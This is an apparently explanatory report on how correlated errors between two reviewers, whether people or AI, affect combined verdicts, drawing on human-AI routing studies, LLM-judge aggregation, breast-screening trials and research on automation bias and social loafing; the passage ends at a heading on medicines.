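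The chance of an error after a split verdict is the same whether or not the reviewers' mistakes overlap, because overlap makes disagreement 40% less common on both errors and sound items. This holds only if phi is the same in both tables. If the misses overlapped but the false alarms didn't, an item flagged by only one reviewer would have an 11% chance of being an error, and the break-even cost ratio would rise from 4.75 to 7.9.

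When the reviewers are equally good, this calculation only shows which simple rule to use. The "both" rule is best if a miss is between 0.23 and 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm, and the "either" rule is best if it is between 4.75 and 180 times as bad. Above 180, even items that both reviewers passed are worth acting on.

Weighing the evidence makes a bigger difference when one reviewer is better. Suppose A misses 5% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound items, while B misses 20% and wrongly flags 10%. If they failed independently, an item flagged only by B would have a 4.3% chance of containing an error. With a phi of 0.4 in both tables, the chance drops to 0.7%, because A also flags almost every error B finds. Unless misses are extremely costly, the team should ignore B when A disagrees.

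Assuming independence is most dangerous when errors are rare. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean 83.1%. But if their verdicts had a phi of just 0.05 among both the sick and the healthy, two flags would mean only 46%, and with a phi of 0.4 they would mean 12%. Almost all of this drop comes from shared false alarms, which would be extremely rare if the doctor and the AI were independent. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* recommends testing for conditional independence before combining results this way.

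### Counting the same evidence twice

People often treat overlapping evidence as separate confirmation, a tendency economists call correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues modeled what happens when someone with this tendency gets advice from an AI. They represent knowledge as a pool of clues, and the person and the AI each have some of them. The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It differs from phi, which measures shared failures rather than shared evidence.

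Suppose a doctor estimates a quantity by averaging ten equally reliable clues, and an AI averages four, three of which the doctor also has. The overlap coefficient is 0.75. If the doctor treats the AI's estimate as new evidence, the combined estimate is an average of 14 clues in which three count twice. If each clue has an error variance of 1, the variances are

doctor alone = 1 / 10 = 0.100

doctor with AI = (8 × 1² + 3 × 2²) / 14² = 20 / 196 = 0.102

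The advice contains a new clue, but it makes the doctor slightly less accurate. A doctor who knew about the overlap would give the AI's estimate less weight and reduce the variance to 0.097.

In this model, advice can do harm only if the person already has more than half of the AI's clues and the AI is weak. With the same overlap of 0.75, an AI with eight clues would reduce the doctor's variance to 0.093. If the AI is much stronger than the person, the person's double counting makes the combined verdict less accurate than the AI's own. Neither problem would arise for someone who combined the evidence perfectly, because extra information can't hurt such a person on average.

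*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions. If the person and the AI are equally capable, the best weight on each one's evidence is 1 / (1 + overlap). Suppose an error was as likely as not beforehand, each reviewer is 80% sure there is one, and the overlap is 0.5. Their combined confidence should be 86%, but someone who ignored the overlap would be 94% sure. If the threshold for acting is 50%, the decision is the same either way. Ignoring the overlap would change the decision only if the threshold were between 86% and 94%.

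Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions, stated their confidence, and then saw an AI's answer before giving a final answer. They analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, who worked with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%.

People's main mistake was giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have given it, not correlation neglect. The data ruled out that they ignored overlap completely, but not that they partly ignored it. The experiment was also a weak test of correlation neglect because there was little overlap: the estimated coefficients were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. In the model, distrust even protects people from double counting. At the level of trust measured here, a weak AI would harm someone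 who ignored overlap only if the coefficient were above about 0.86.

Reweighting the evidence had mixed results. When people and GPT-4o disagreed, a statistical rule based on the person's confidence and the AI's record on each question raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, which was still just below GPT-4o's 88.4% alone. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than people. Kong and colleagues note that people could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, whereas the rule used only two numbers.

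### When more judges don't help

With larger panels, assuming independence can lead to the wrong decision as well as the wrong level of confidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) represents a panel with an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Each judge has its own tendency to flag items, and each pair of judges has a coupling. A positive coupling makes the two more likely to flag an item together than their separate tendencies would imply.

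In their example, three judges review items, half of which contain errors. Judges 1 and 3 usually agree, and Judge 2 tends to differ from both. On one item, Judge 1 finds no error, while Judges 2 and 3 flag one. A method that uses each judge's exact miss and false-alarm rates but assumes conditional independence puts the chance of an error at 96.8%. The true chance is 3.8%. Multiplying the separate rates predicts this pattern of votes on 7% of items with errors, but because of the dependence between the judges, it appears on only 0.02% of them, compared with 0.48% of sound items.

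The example proves the reversal is possible, but it is contrived. Judges 1 and 3 are wrong more than 80% of the time, and the pattern appears on only about one item in 400. Over all eight possible patterns, the method that assumes independence is right 83.8% of the time, and the best possible method is right 86.2% of the time.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges may never close such a gap, even if every judge is better than chance. Suppose about 16% of judges flag a typical sound item. Most errors are flagged by 98% of judges, but one error in twenty falls in a shared blind spot and is flagged by only 2%. With a few hundred judges, 2% is easy to tell from 16%, so a method that models the blind spot can identify these errors by their unusually low number of flags. A method that assumes independence counts the low number as overwhelming evidence that the item is sound,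 so it keeps missing one error in twenty however many judges vote.

This works only because the blind spot leaves a recognisable pattern. If 16% of judges had also flagged the errors in the blind spot, those errors would look just like sound items, and no way of combining the votes could find them. With two reviewers, the same pattern would make two clean verdicts more suspicious than one, which is very unlikely if the reviewers are competent.

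The method did well on real data, where ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, judged whether passages were relevant, comments were toxic and summaries were accurate. The table shows how often each way of combining their votes gave the right answer.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
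| Same couplings for both kinds of item | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Separate couplings for each kind | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Most of the gain comes from including couplings between judges at all. If the couplings are the same for both kinds of item, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights and a threshold adjusted for the overlap between judges. If the couplings differ, the best rule also has to take into account which *pairs* of judges flagged the item.

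These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned the methods' settings by hand to maximize performance. The comparison also leaves out the best single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge beat the majority vote on three of the four datasets, and reweighting the votes did not make up the difference.

### What it takes to estimate the overlap

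Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the couplings without an answer key. Like Dawid and Skene's method, their procedure alternates between guessing which items contain errors and estimating how the judges behave. But it predicts each judge's vote from the other judges' votes, instead of treating the votes as conditionally independent.

This needs many judges and many items. With separate couplings, ten judges have 111 unknowns, and the experiments used 1,000 to 3,000 items. With fewer than five judges, there are more unknowns than vote-pattern proportions to estimate them from, so two reviewers are far too few.

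Working out how to combine two reviewers' verdicts therefore requires items with known answers and both reviewers' verdicts on each one. Separate accuracy figures for each reviewer are not enough. Only five of the eleven ultrasound studies that Hudak and colleagues pooled reported how often the two signs appeared together in both affected and healthy babies. The studies that reported each sign separately could not be used to estimate overlap. Measuring how people combine evidence, as Kong and colleagues did, also requires each person's judgement before and after they see the AI's.

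A team with such data can skip phi and the likelihood ratios. It only has to calculate what share of items contained errors when both reviewers raised a flag, when only A did, when only B did, and when neither did. It then acts on every combination for which the expected loss from ignoring the item exceeds the expected loss from a false alarm. These figures apply only to batches with a similar overall share of errors; for other batches, the team has to adjust the odds.

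Simple rules do about as well as more complex ones when the reviewers are similarly accurate. In a simulation by Balasubramanian and colleagues with six strong, independent judges, a plain majority was right 99.5% of the time and a weighted vote 99.7%. With six judges of very uneven quality, the figures were 59.7% and 72.6%. For two equally good reviewers, the choice is usually between acting on either flag and requiring both, and a rough idea of the error rate and the consequences of a wrong verdict is often enough to decide.

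## Does pairing a person with an AI catch more errors than either alone?

A person and an AI often make different mistakes, so always choosing the better of their two answers would be much more accurate than relying on either alone. On most tasks, the methods researchers have tested achieve little of that gain. The best results come from fact-checking and breast screening, where people can look for more evidence instead of just weighing two verdicts.

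### The most a pair could gain

Shi and colleagues had people and AI models judge the same 3,957 items from eight datasets related to AI safety. Depending on the item, they judged whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, decided whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or answered a factual question. Three people answered each item without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's verdict. The table compares the committees with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed.

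| | Committee right | Committee wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

If the committees and Sonnet had failed independently, both would have been wrong on 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0% of items, not 22.0%. Phi was 0.39 for this table and 0.41 on the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing. Phi between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash was 0.60. The committees were slightly less accurate than Gemini, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

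Routing means choosing, for each item, whose answer to use. An ideal router would pick the right answer whenever either reviewer had one. Its accuracy, called oracle accuracy, is 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0% here. On the test items, oracle accuracy was 78–79% for a committee paired with either model and 74.9% for the two models paired with each other.

A real router affects only the 28.2% of items on which exactly one reviewer is right:

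router's accuracy = 49.8% + 28.2% × share of these items it settles correctly

Always siding with Sonnet settles 55% of the disagreements correctly, so a router is useful only if it does better than that. A router that settled 70% of them correctly would have an overall accuracy of 69.5%.

### Why oracle accuracy is too optimistic

An ideal router can gain accuracy even from guesses, because when a question has only two possible answers and the reviewers disagree, one of them must be right. If a coin toss replaced the committee on such questions and Sonnet was still right 65.3% of the time, oracle accuracy would be 65.3% + 34.7% / 2 = 82.7%. That is higher than the real figure, but no router could identify which coin tosses were correct.

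This matters for one dataset, in which reviewers had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and the committees 46.1%, both close to chance, yet oracle accuracy was 70.4%.

Other disagreements also follow a pattern, but resolving them doesn't always require a person. In CulturalBench, reviewers mark each of four statements about a culture as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one statement true and only one side was right, the committee was right on 96 of 119 items. Those 96 are about a quarter of all the test items on which only the committee was right. For Gemini, the same pattern accounts for 187 of 418. But 1,141 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true statement, so Sonnet may mainly have misjudged the format, which clearer instructions might fix.

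The household robot tasks are better evidence that people add something. On instructions that named specific objects and actions, the committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. The committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. A robot that refused whenever either reviewer objected would therefore avoid those 48 unsafe tasks but also turn down the 15 safe ones.

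The size of the gap also depends on how Shi and colleagues chose the tasks. They looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected one on detecting hidden backdoors in code because the model already scored 95.8%, which left at most 4.2 points for a partner to add.

### How much routing gained

Most of the routers relied on confidence. Shi and colleagues measured the models' confidence either by prompting the models to state it or by sampling five answers and checking how closely the answers agreed. People rated their own confidence on a five-point scale. One rule chose the more confident side. Another used the committee's answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and a third used both confidence scores to predict which side was right.

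Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the routed answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better reviewer's.

That average gives each combination equal weight, whether the dataset has 58 test items or 1,227. Across all the test items, the best rule for Sonnet and the unassisted committees raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. The ideal router would have raised it by 12 points. The rule was right in about 58% of the disputes, compared with 55% for always siding with Sonnet.

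### Why confidence didn't find the errors

Shi and colleagues also calibrated the confidence scores, adjusting them so that, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. But a calibrated score can still be useless for routing. If a model is right on 65% of items and its confidence is always 65%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

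A router needs scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and agreement within the human committees had an AUROC of 0.64. Calibration can't do much to raise these values, because it adjusts the scores without changing their order.

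The adjusted scores matched the models' accuracy fairly well across all the datasets combined, but within a single dataset they were off by an average of 14 to 18 percentage points.

Even an informative confidence score may not help decide whose answer to use, because the items that make a model unsure are often hard for people too. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of the items it is confident about and 45% of the others, while people are right on 70% and 43%. The AI's confidence predicts its accuracy well, but the AI is the better choice in both groups. Shi and colleagues found that low confidence was a reason to prefer the committees on one task but not on another. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, the committees won 33 of 50 disputes on CulturalBench but only 11 of 28 on a set of reasoning puzzles.

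Another weakness of agreement between repeated answers is that it reveals a model's random mistakes but not its consistent ones. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that the committee got right, so the router kept Sonnet's answer. People can be consistently wrong too. On some puzzles, two of the three people wrongly answered "unknown" to every part, and the router chose their answers over those of a model that was right but less consistent.

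Shi and colleagues also tried a router that used only the question, not confidence. A language model routed the cases using written rules about what people and AI are good at, such as sending cases of social manipulation to people and cases of sabotage hidden in technical work to the AI. The router's accuracy averaged 1.1 points below the AI's alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The rules came from an earlier set of tasks and don't seem to have carried over to the new ones. The patterns in CulturalBench and the robot tasks, which Shi and colleagues found by searching through the test results, could also fail to carry over to new tasks.

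### Where routing has worked

The rules came from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which had also found little benefit from routing. On its 952 test items, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, a majority vote of three people 49.9%, and the best router 69.3%. The router's 0.4-point gain over GPT-5-mini is only four items, and Xu and colleagues calculate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small.

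Routing was harder for them because the AI was much better than the people. On 8.9% of items, the people were right and the AI was wrong. Always following the AI would settle about three-quarters of the disputes correctly. On three datasets about detecting deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with a single kind of task. They built an AI model that searches the web to check whether a sentence written by Gemini is accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right on 87.7%, and the majority verdict of several people was right on 80.6%. The AI ran its check 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

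Jain and colleagues used the people's verdict whenever this share was 62% or lower, as it was for 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, so using the people's verdict there raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The true gain may be a little smaller, because they chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured it on. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

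Routing worked here because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's as the AI became unsure. The other two studies also succeeded most clearly on factual questions that people could look up. In Shi and colleagues' data, routing between Sonnet and the committees raised accuracy on the FACTS dataset from 81.2% to 86.2%. Xu and colleagues gained 1.6 points on the same kind of question, but this was a difference of only three items. If an AI is unsure because it hasn't found the right source, a person with a search engine still has a good chance of finding it.

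### When AI help spreads the AI's mistakes

A team can also have the AI help the person answer, instead of choosing between two finished answers. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the item into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

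The table shows how the committees did with and without help. The rows on both being wrong and on phi are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Sonnet, no help | Sonnet, suggested answers | Gemini, no help | Gemini, smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Committee right where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
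| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| Phi | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The model's help made little difference to the committees' overall accuracy, because they did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. With help, their failures overlapped much more with the model's. At a phi of 0.62 or 0.68, pairing the model with an assisted committee would add no more than pairing it with a second model. Judged by overall accuracy alone, Gemini's help would have looked like a modest success.

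Offering alternatives did not stop people from following the model. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of people who chose a suggestion picked the right one on deception questions, and 16% did on questions about chatbot replies. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so guessing at random would have done much better. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, but they could read its reasons.

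One item shows how a plausible argument can mislead people. A chatbot told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male, and then said in a second message that it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who judged the second message without help called it deceptive. Sonnet's panel included the argument that the chatbot "correctly states it doesn't have information", and two of the three people who saw the panel said the message was not deceptive.

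The comparison was not randomised, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study, and the groups could be very different. For example, 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, and 43 judged them with Gemini's smaller questions. On two of the datasets, the AI helpers had no web search, although the models in the comparison did, so people may have followed bad advice that differed from the answer the model was scored on.

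Shi and colleagues also had to fix two errors in the unassisted results before calculating the published figures. An early version of the analysis included old responses, which gave some unassisted committees about seven members instead of three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so this made help look harmful. On CulturalBench, the software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the answers given with Gemini's help. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of help on that dataset.

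Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Splitting items into smaller questions failed on deception, where people and the AI together got none of the 17 test items right. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI asked people about the gardening advice but never whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

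### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues looked for help that would be useful even when the AI was wrong. For sentences the AI was unsure about, they gave separate groups of people different parts of its work. The best version showed search results and quotations from websites, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict.

When the AI was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help. This second difference could be due to chance, but the evidence did no measurable harm. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 84–86%, but clearly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

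In a larger experiment, Jain and colleagues combined this kind of help with routing. A majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences that went to people, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. That was 3.6 points higher than the AI alone and two points higher than routing with unaided people.

Practice may explain part of the two-point gain, because many of those people could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Showing people evidence no longer made a measurable difference to their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Routing with these practised, unaided people reached 90.3% accuracy.

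### Breast screening with AI

Breast screening provides evidence from real decisions. MASAI, the largest completed trial, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. It also highlighted suspicious areas for them, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

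The main outcome was interval cancers, the ones that surface after a clear screening result and before the next round is due.

| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less reading, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*. That makes the result impressive even if the AI prevented no interval cancers. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its aim of showing that AI support was not much worse than double reading, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

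The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes more from finding extra cancers at screening than from having fewer interval cancers, which surface between screenings. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, a difference of 76. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference of 11. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might otherwise have been found at the next one, and a few might never have caused harm.

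MASAI can't show how often the AI and the radiologists would have missed the same cancers, because the radiologists saw the AI's marks and the AI's output determined how many of them read each scan. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and an AI each read the scans of 55,581 women without access to the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

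| Who read the scan | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

This is a direct comparison of two possible partners for the same radiologist. The AI caught 11 more of the first radiologist's misses than the second radiologist did. It also flagged more cases that the first radiologist had not, which led to 868 more discussions, but enough of these flags were dismissed in discussion that slightly fewer women were recalled.

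The pair also found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, but it made 695 more recalls, or about 46 for each extra cancer.

In the discussions, doctors may have dismissed the AI's flags more readily than the radiologists'. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged the scan than if a radiologist had. One explanation is that doctors who knew two colleagues had seen nothing wanted strong signs of cancer before recalling a woman because of the AI's flag. If so, they may have dismissed some cancers that only the AI had noticed, and the trial would understate how much the AI can help find cancers.

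### The missing cell

Even ScreenTrustCAD can't show whether the AI and the radiologists fail independently. Doctors did further tests only on women whose scans the AI or a radiologist had flagged, so nobody knows how many cancers the AI and both radiologists missed. If a flag from either radiologist counts as a flag from the radiologists, the AI and the radiologists both caught 227 of the cancers, the AI alone caught 19, and the radiologists alone caught 23.

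The table shows how much depends on that number.

| Cancers all three missed | AI's catch rate | Share of the radiologists' misses that the AI caught | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 0.00 |
| 20 | 85% | 49% | 0.40 |
| 98 | 67% | 16% | 0.74 |

The first row is the capture-recapture estimate, 19 × 23 / 227, which assumes the readers fail independently. The last row assumes interval cancers appeared at the same rate as with double reading in MASAI, and counts every one as a miss. The middle row counts only about a fifth of them as misses, roughly the share that radiologists in earlier reviews could see on the original scan in hindsight. So the results fit anything from complete independence to a very strong overlap in what the readers miss.

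Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months, which would narrow this range. A much larger trial has now begun in the UK and will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second radiologist, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

### Why screening may differ from the rating studies

The biggest difference between the rating studies and breast screening is probably what happens after a disagreement. In the rating studies, a router had to choose between two answers using little more than each side's confidence. In breast screening, a flag leads to a discussion, then to more scans and perhaps a biopsy, which shows the right answer with near certainty, as an ideal router would. Screening can therefore act on flags from either reader and clear most false alarms later.

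More tests can also find cancers that the original reading missed. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a trial in which an AI picked out women who seemed to be at high risk even though their mammograms looked clear. "Early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI scan. The AI only had to select women for a better test, not decide whether they had cancer.

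The people also differed in expertise. The radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD had a median of 17 years' experience, while most of the raters were members of the public recruited online. Experts might correct more of an AI's mistakes or be better at ignoring bad advice, but none of these studies compared experts with novices on the same task.

The studies also used different standards for success. Shi and colleagues tested whether a pair could beat the better of its two members. MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists and had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

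Better outcomes in MASAI don't rule out the copying seen in the rating studies. With Gemini's help, the committees became two points more accurate overall, even though they corrected far fewer of its mistakes. Radiologists who see an AI's marks could likewise find more cancers overall but miss more of those the AI leaves unmarked. A trial could detect this only if radiologists recorded a verdict before seeing the marks.

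## How can two reviewers be kept from making the same mistakes?

The most accurate candidate is not always the best second reviewer. Suppose reviewer A misses 10% of errors. Candidate B also misses 10%, but B's misses overlap heavily with A's, with a phi of 0.6. Candidate C misses 20%, with a phi of only 0.1. The joint miss rates are

A and B = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6.4%

A and C = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 3.2%

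C misses twice as many errors as B but catches 68% of the ones A missed, while B catches 36%. A team that acts on a flag from either reviewer and cares only about misses should pair A with the candidate that catches more of the errors A misses, which here is C.

### When the more accurate candidate is better

C's advantage over B depends on its low overlap with A. If C's phi with A were 0.37 instead of 0.1, A and C would together miss 6.4% of errors, the same as A and B. C's own accuracy matters less. With a phi of 0.1, C could miss 49% of all errors before A and C did worse than A and B.

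The order of B and C reverses if the team acts only when both reviewers flag an item, because the team then misses 13.6% of errors with B and 26.8% with C.

False alarms can also reverse it. Suppose A and B each wrongly flag 5% of sound items and C wrongly flags 10%, with the same phi values as before. The table shows the results for a batch of 10,000 items, 1,000 of which contain errors, if the team acts on any item that either reviewer flags.

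| | A alone | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 100 | 64 | 32 |
| False alarms | 450 | 621 | 1,246 |

Choosing C over B catches 32 more errors but raises 625 more false alarms, about 20 for each extra error. C is the better partner only if a miss is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than 4.75 times as bad, the team should add neither candidate.

B and C would each have to review the 8,650 items that A passed, so C would catch more errors per dollar unless it costs more than 1.9 times as much per item as B.

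The team can compare the candidates by giving both the same errors that A missed, mixed with sound items. A hundred such errors are enough to tell a catch rate of 36% from one of 68%.

### Hiding the first verdict

A second reviewer who copies the first one's verdict adds little, even if well chosen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

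| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If we treat the suggestions as one reviewer and the radiologist as the other, the phi between their errors is roughly 0.56 for the inexperienced group and 0.37 for the very experienced one. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so this overlap more likely comes from radiologists copying the suggestions than from mammograms that are hard for everyone. But the drop in accuracy overstates the harm, because it compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice.

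*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without an AI's marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the marks but only 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 60% and 47%, and very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way. The experiment had only three readers at each level, so it is weak evidence that an AI's mistakes don't affect experts, and they did affect the experts in the mammography experiment.

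It is less clear that blind review helps when both reviewers are people. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched noisy images, made to look like mammograms, for a rare letter E among Fs. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. In one experiment the second inspectors worked blind, and in the other they saw marks that seemed to come from their partner. The table shows the share of targets found. For the second experiment, it covers only the last quarter of the images.

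| | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 40% | 36% |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% |
| Both inspectors combined | 71% | 67% |

Cymek concludes that neither method is clearly better. However, the informed experiment didn't test real pairs, because the marks the second inspectors saw came from a script that marked every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. Cymek calculated the combined score by adding the second inspectors' finds to those of first inspectors whose marks they had never seen.

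In the experiment, a reliable partner suddenly started missing every target. The second inspectors found about as many of these unmarked targets as people working alone, so there was no clear sign that they had stopped looking, although each group had only about 19 people. Over all the images, the second inspectors raised 0.4 false alarms each, compared with 1.6 for people working alone, which may be an advantage of informed review. Cymek also cites a breast-screening study in which blind second readings found marginally more cancers but caused slightly more false alarms.

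In the blind experiment, inspectors with these catch rates would together have found 73% of the targets if they had failed independently. They found 71%, which suggests that their misses overlapped only slightly more than independent misses would have. Cymek notes that the teams did slightly better than two independent people working alone would have. This is because each team member found more targets than people working alone did, not because teammates tended to miss different ones. The difference in individual catch rates could be due to chance.

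Blind review also depends on which items the second reviewer gets. If B receives only the items that A passed, B knows A's verdict on every one. In the batch of 10,000, mixing in the 1,350 items that A flagged would keep B blind but add 16% to B's workload.

### Trying less because someone else is checking

A reviewer who knows that someone else will check the same item may try less hard, even without seeing the other verdict. Psychologists call this social loafing. In an earlier experiment by Cymek, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people checked an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. Those who shared the checking with a partner, and expected only the team's performance to count, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the partners did no better than one person working alone.

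Reduced effort by itself would cancel the benefit of a second person only if one person working alone caught about 89% of failures. For example, if a person working alone catches 60% and each partner in a pair catches 45%, partners who fail independently still catch 1 − 0.55² ≈ 70% between them. So either the people in the experiment were very good at the task or the partners tended to miss the same failures.

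The loss of effort disappeared when partners expected feedback on their individual performance. Each partner then found about as many failures as a person working alone, and the team did better than one person. This remedy only requires recording each reviewer's verdicts separately. *Lean back or lean in?* argues that people are likely to loaf with a robot partner too if nobody can tell which of them produced the result.

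A very reliable first reviewer can make the second one worse. Cymek describes a study in which people checked documents for errors after someone else had done so. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if the first checker had been less reliable. In a simulated chemical plant, second inspectors did much less checking if they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not if the verdicts were hidden. The inspectors cut back more than the people searching for letters, possibly because they had other tasks to do at the same time.

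People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare and they seldom find any. This affects both reviewers and may lead them to miss the same errors. To counter this, airport scanners insert fake images of weapons among the real bags. Deliberately planting errors could help in the same way in other kinds of review, and would also provide the individual scores that seem to prevent loafing.

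### Double-checking medicines

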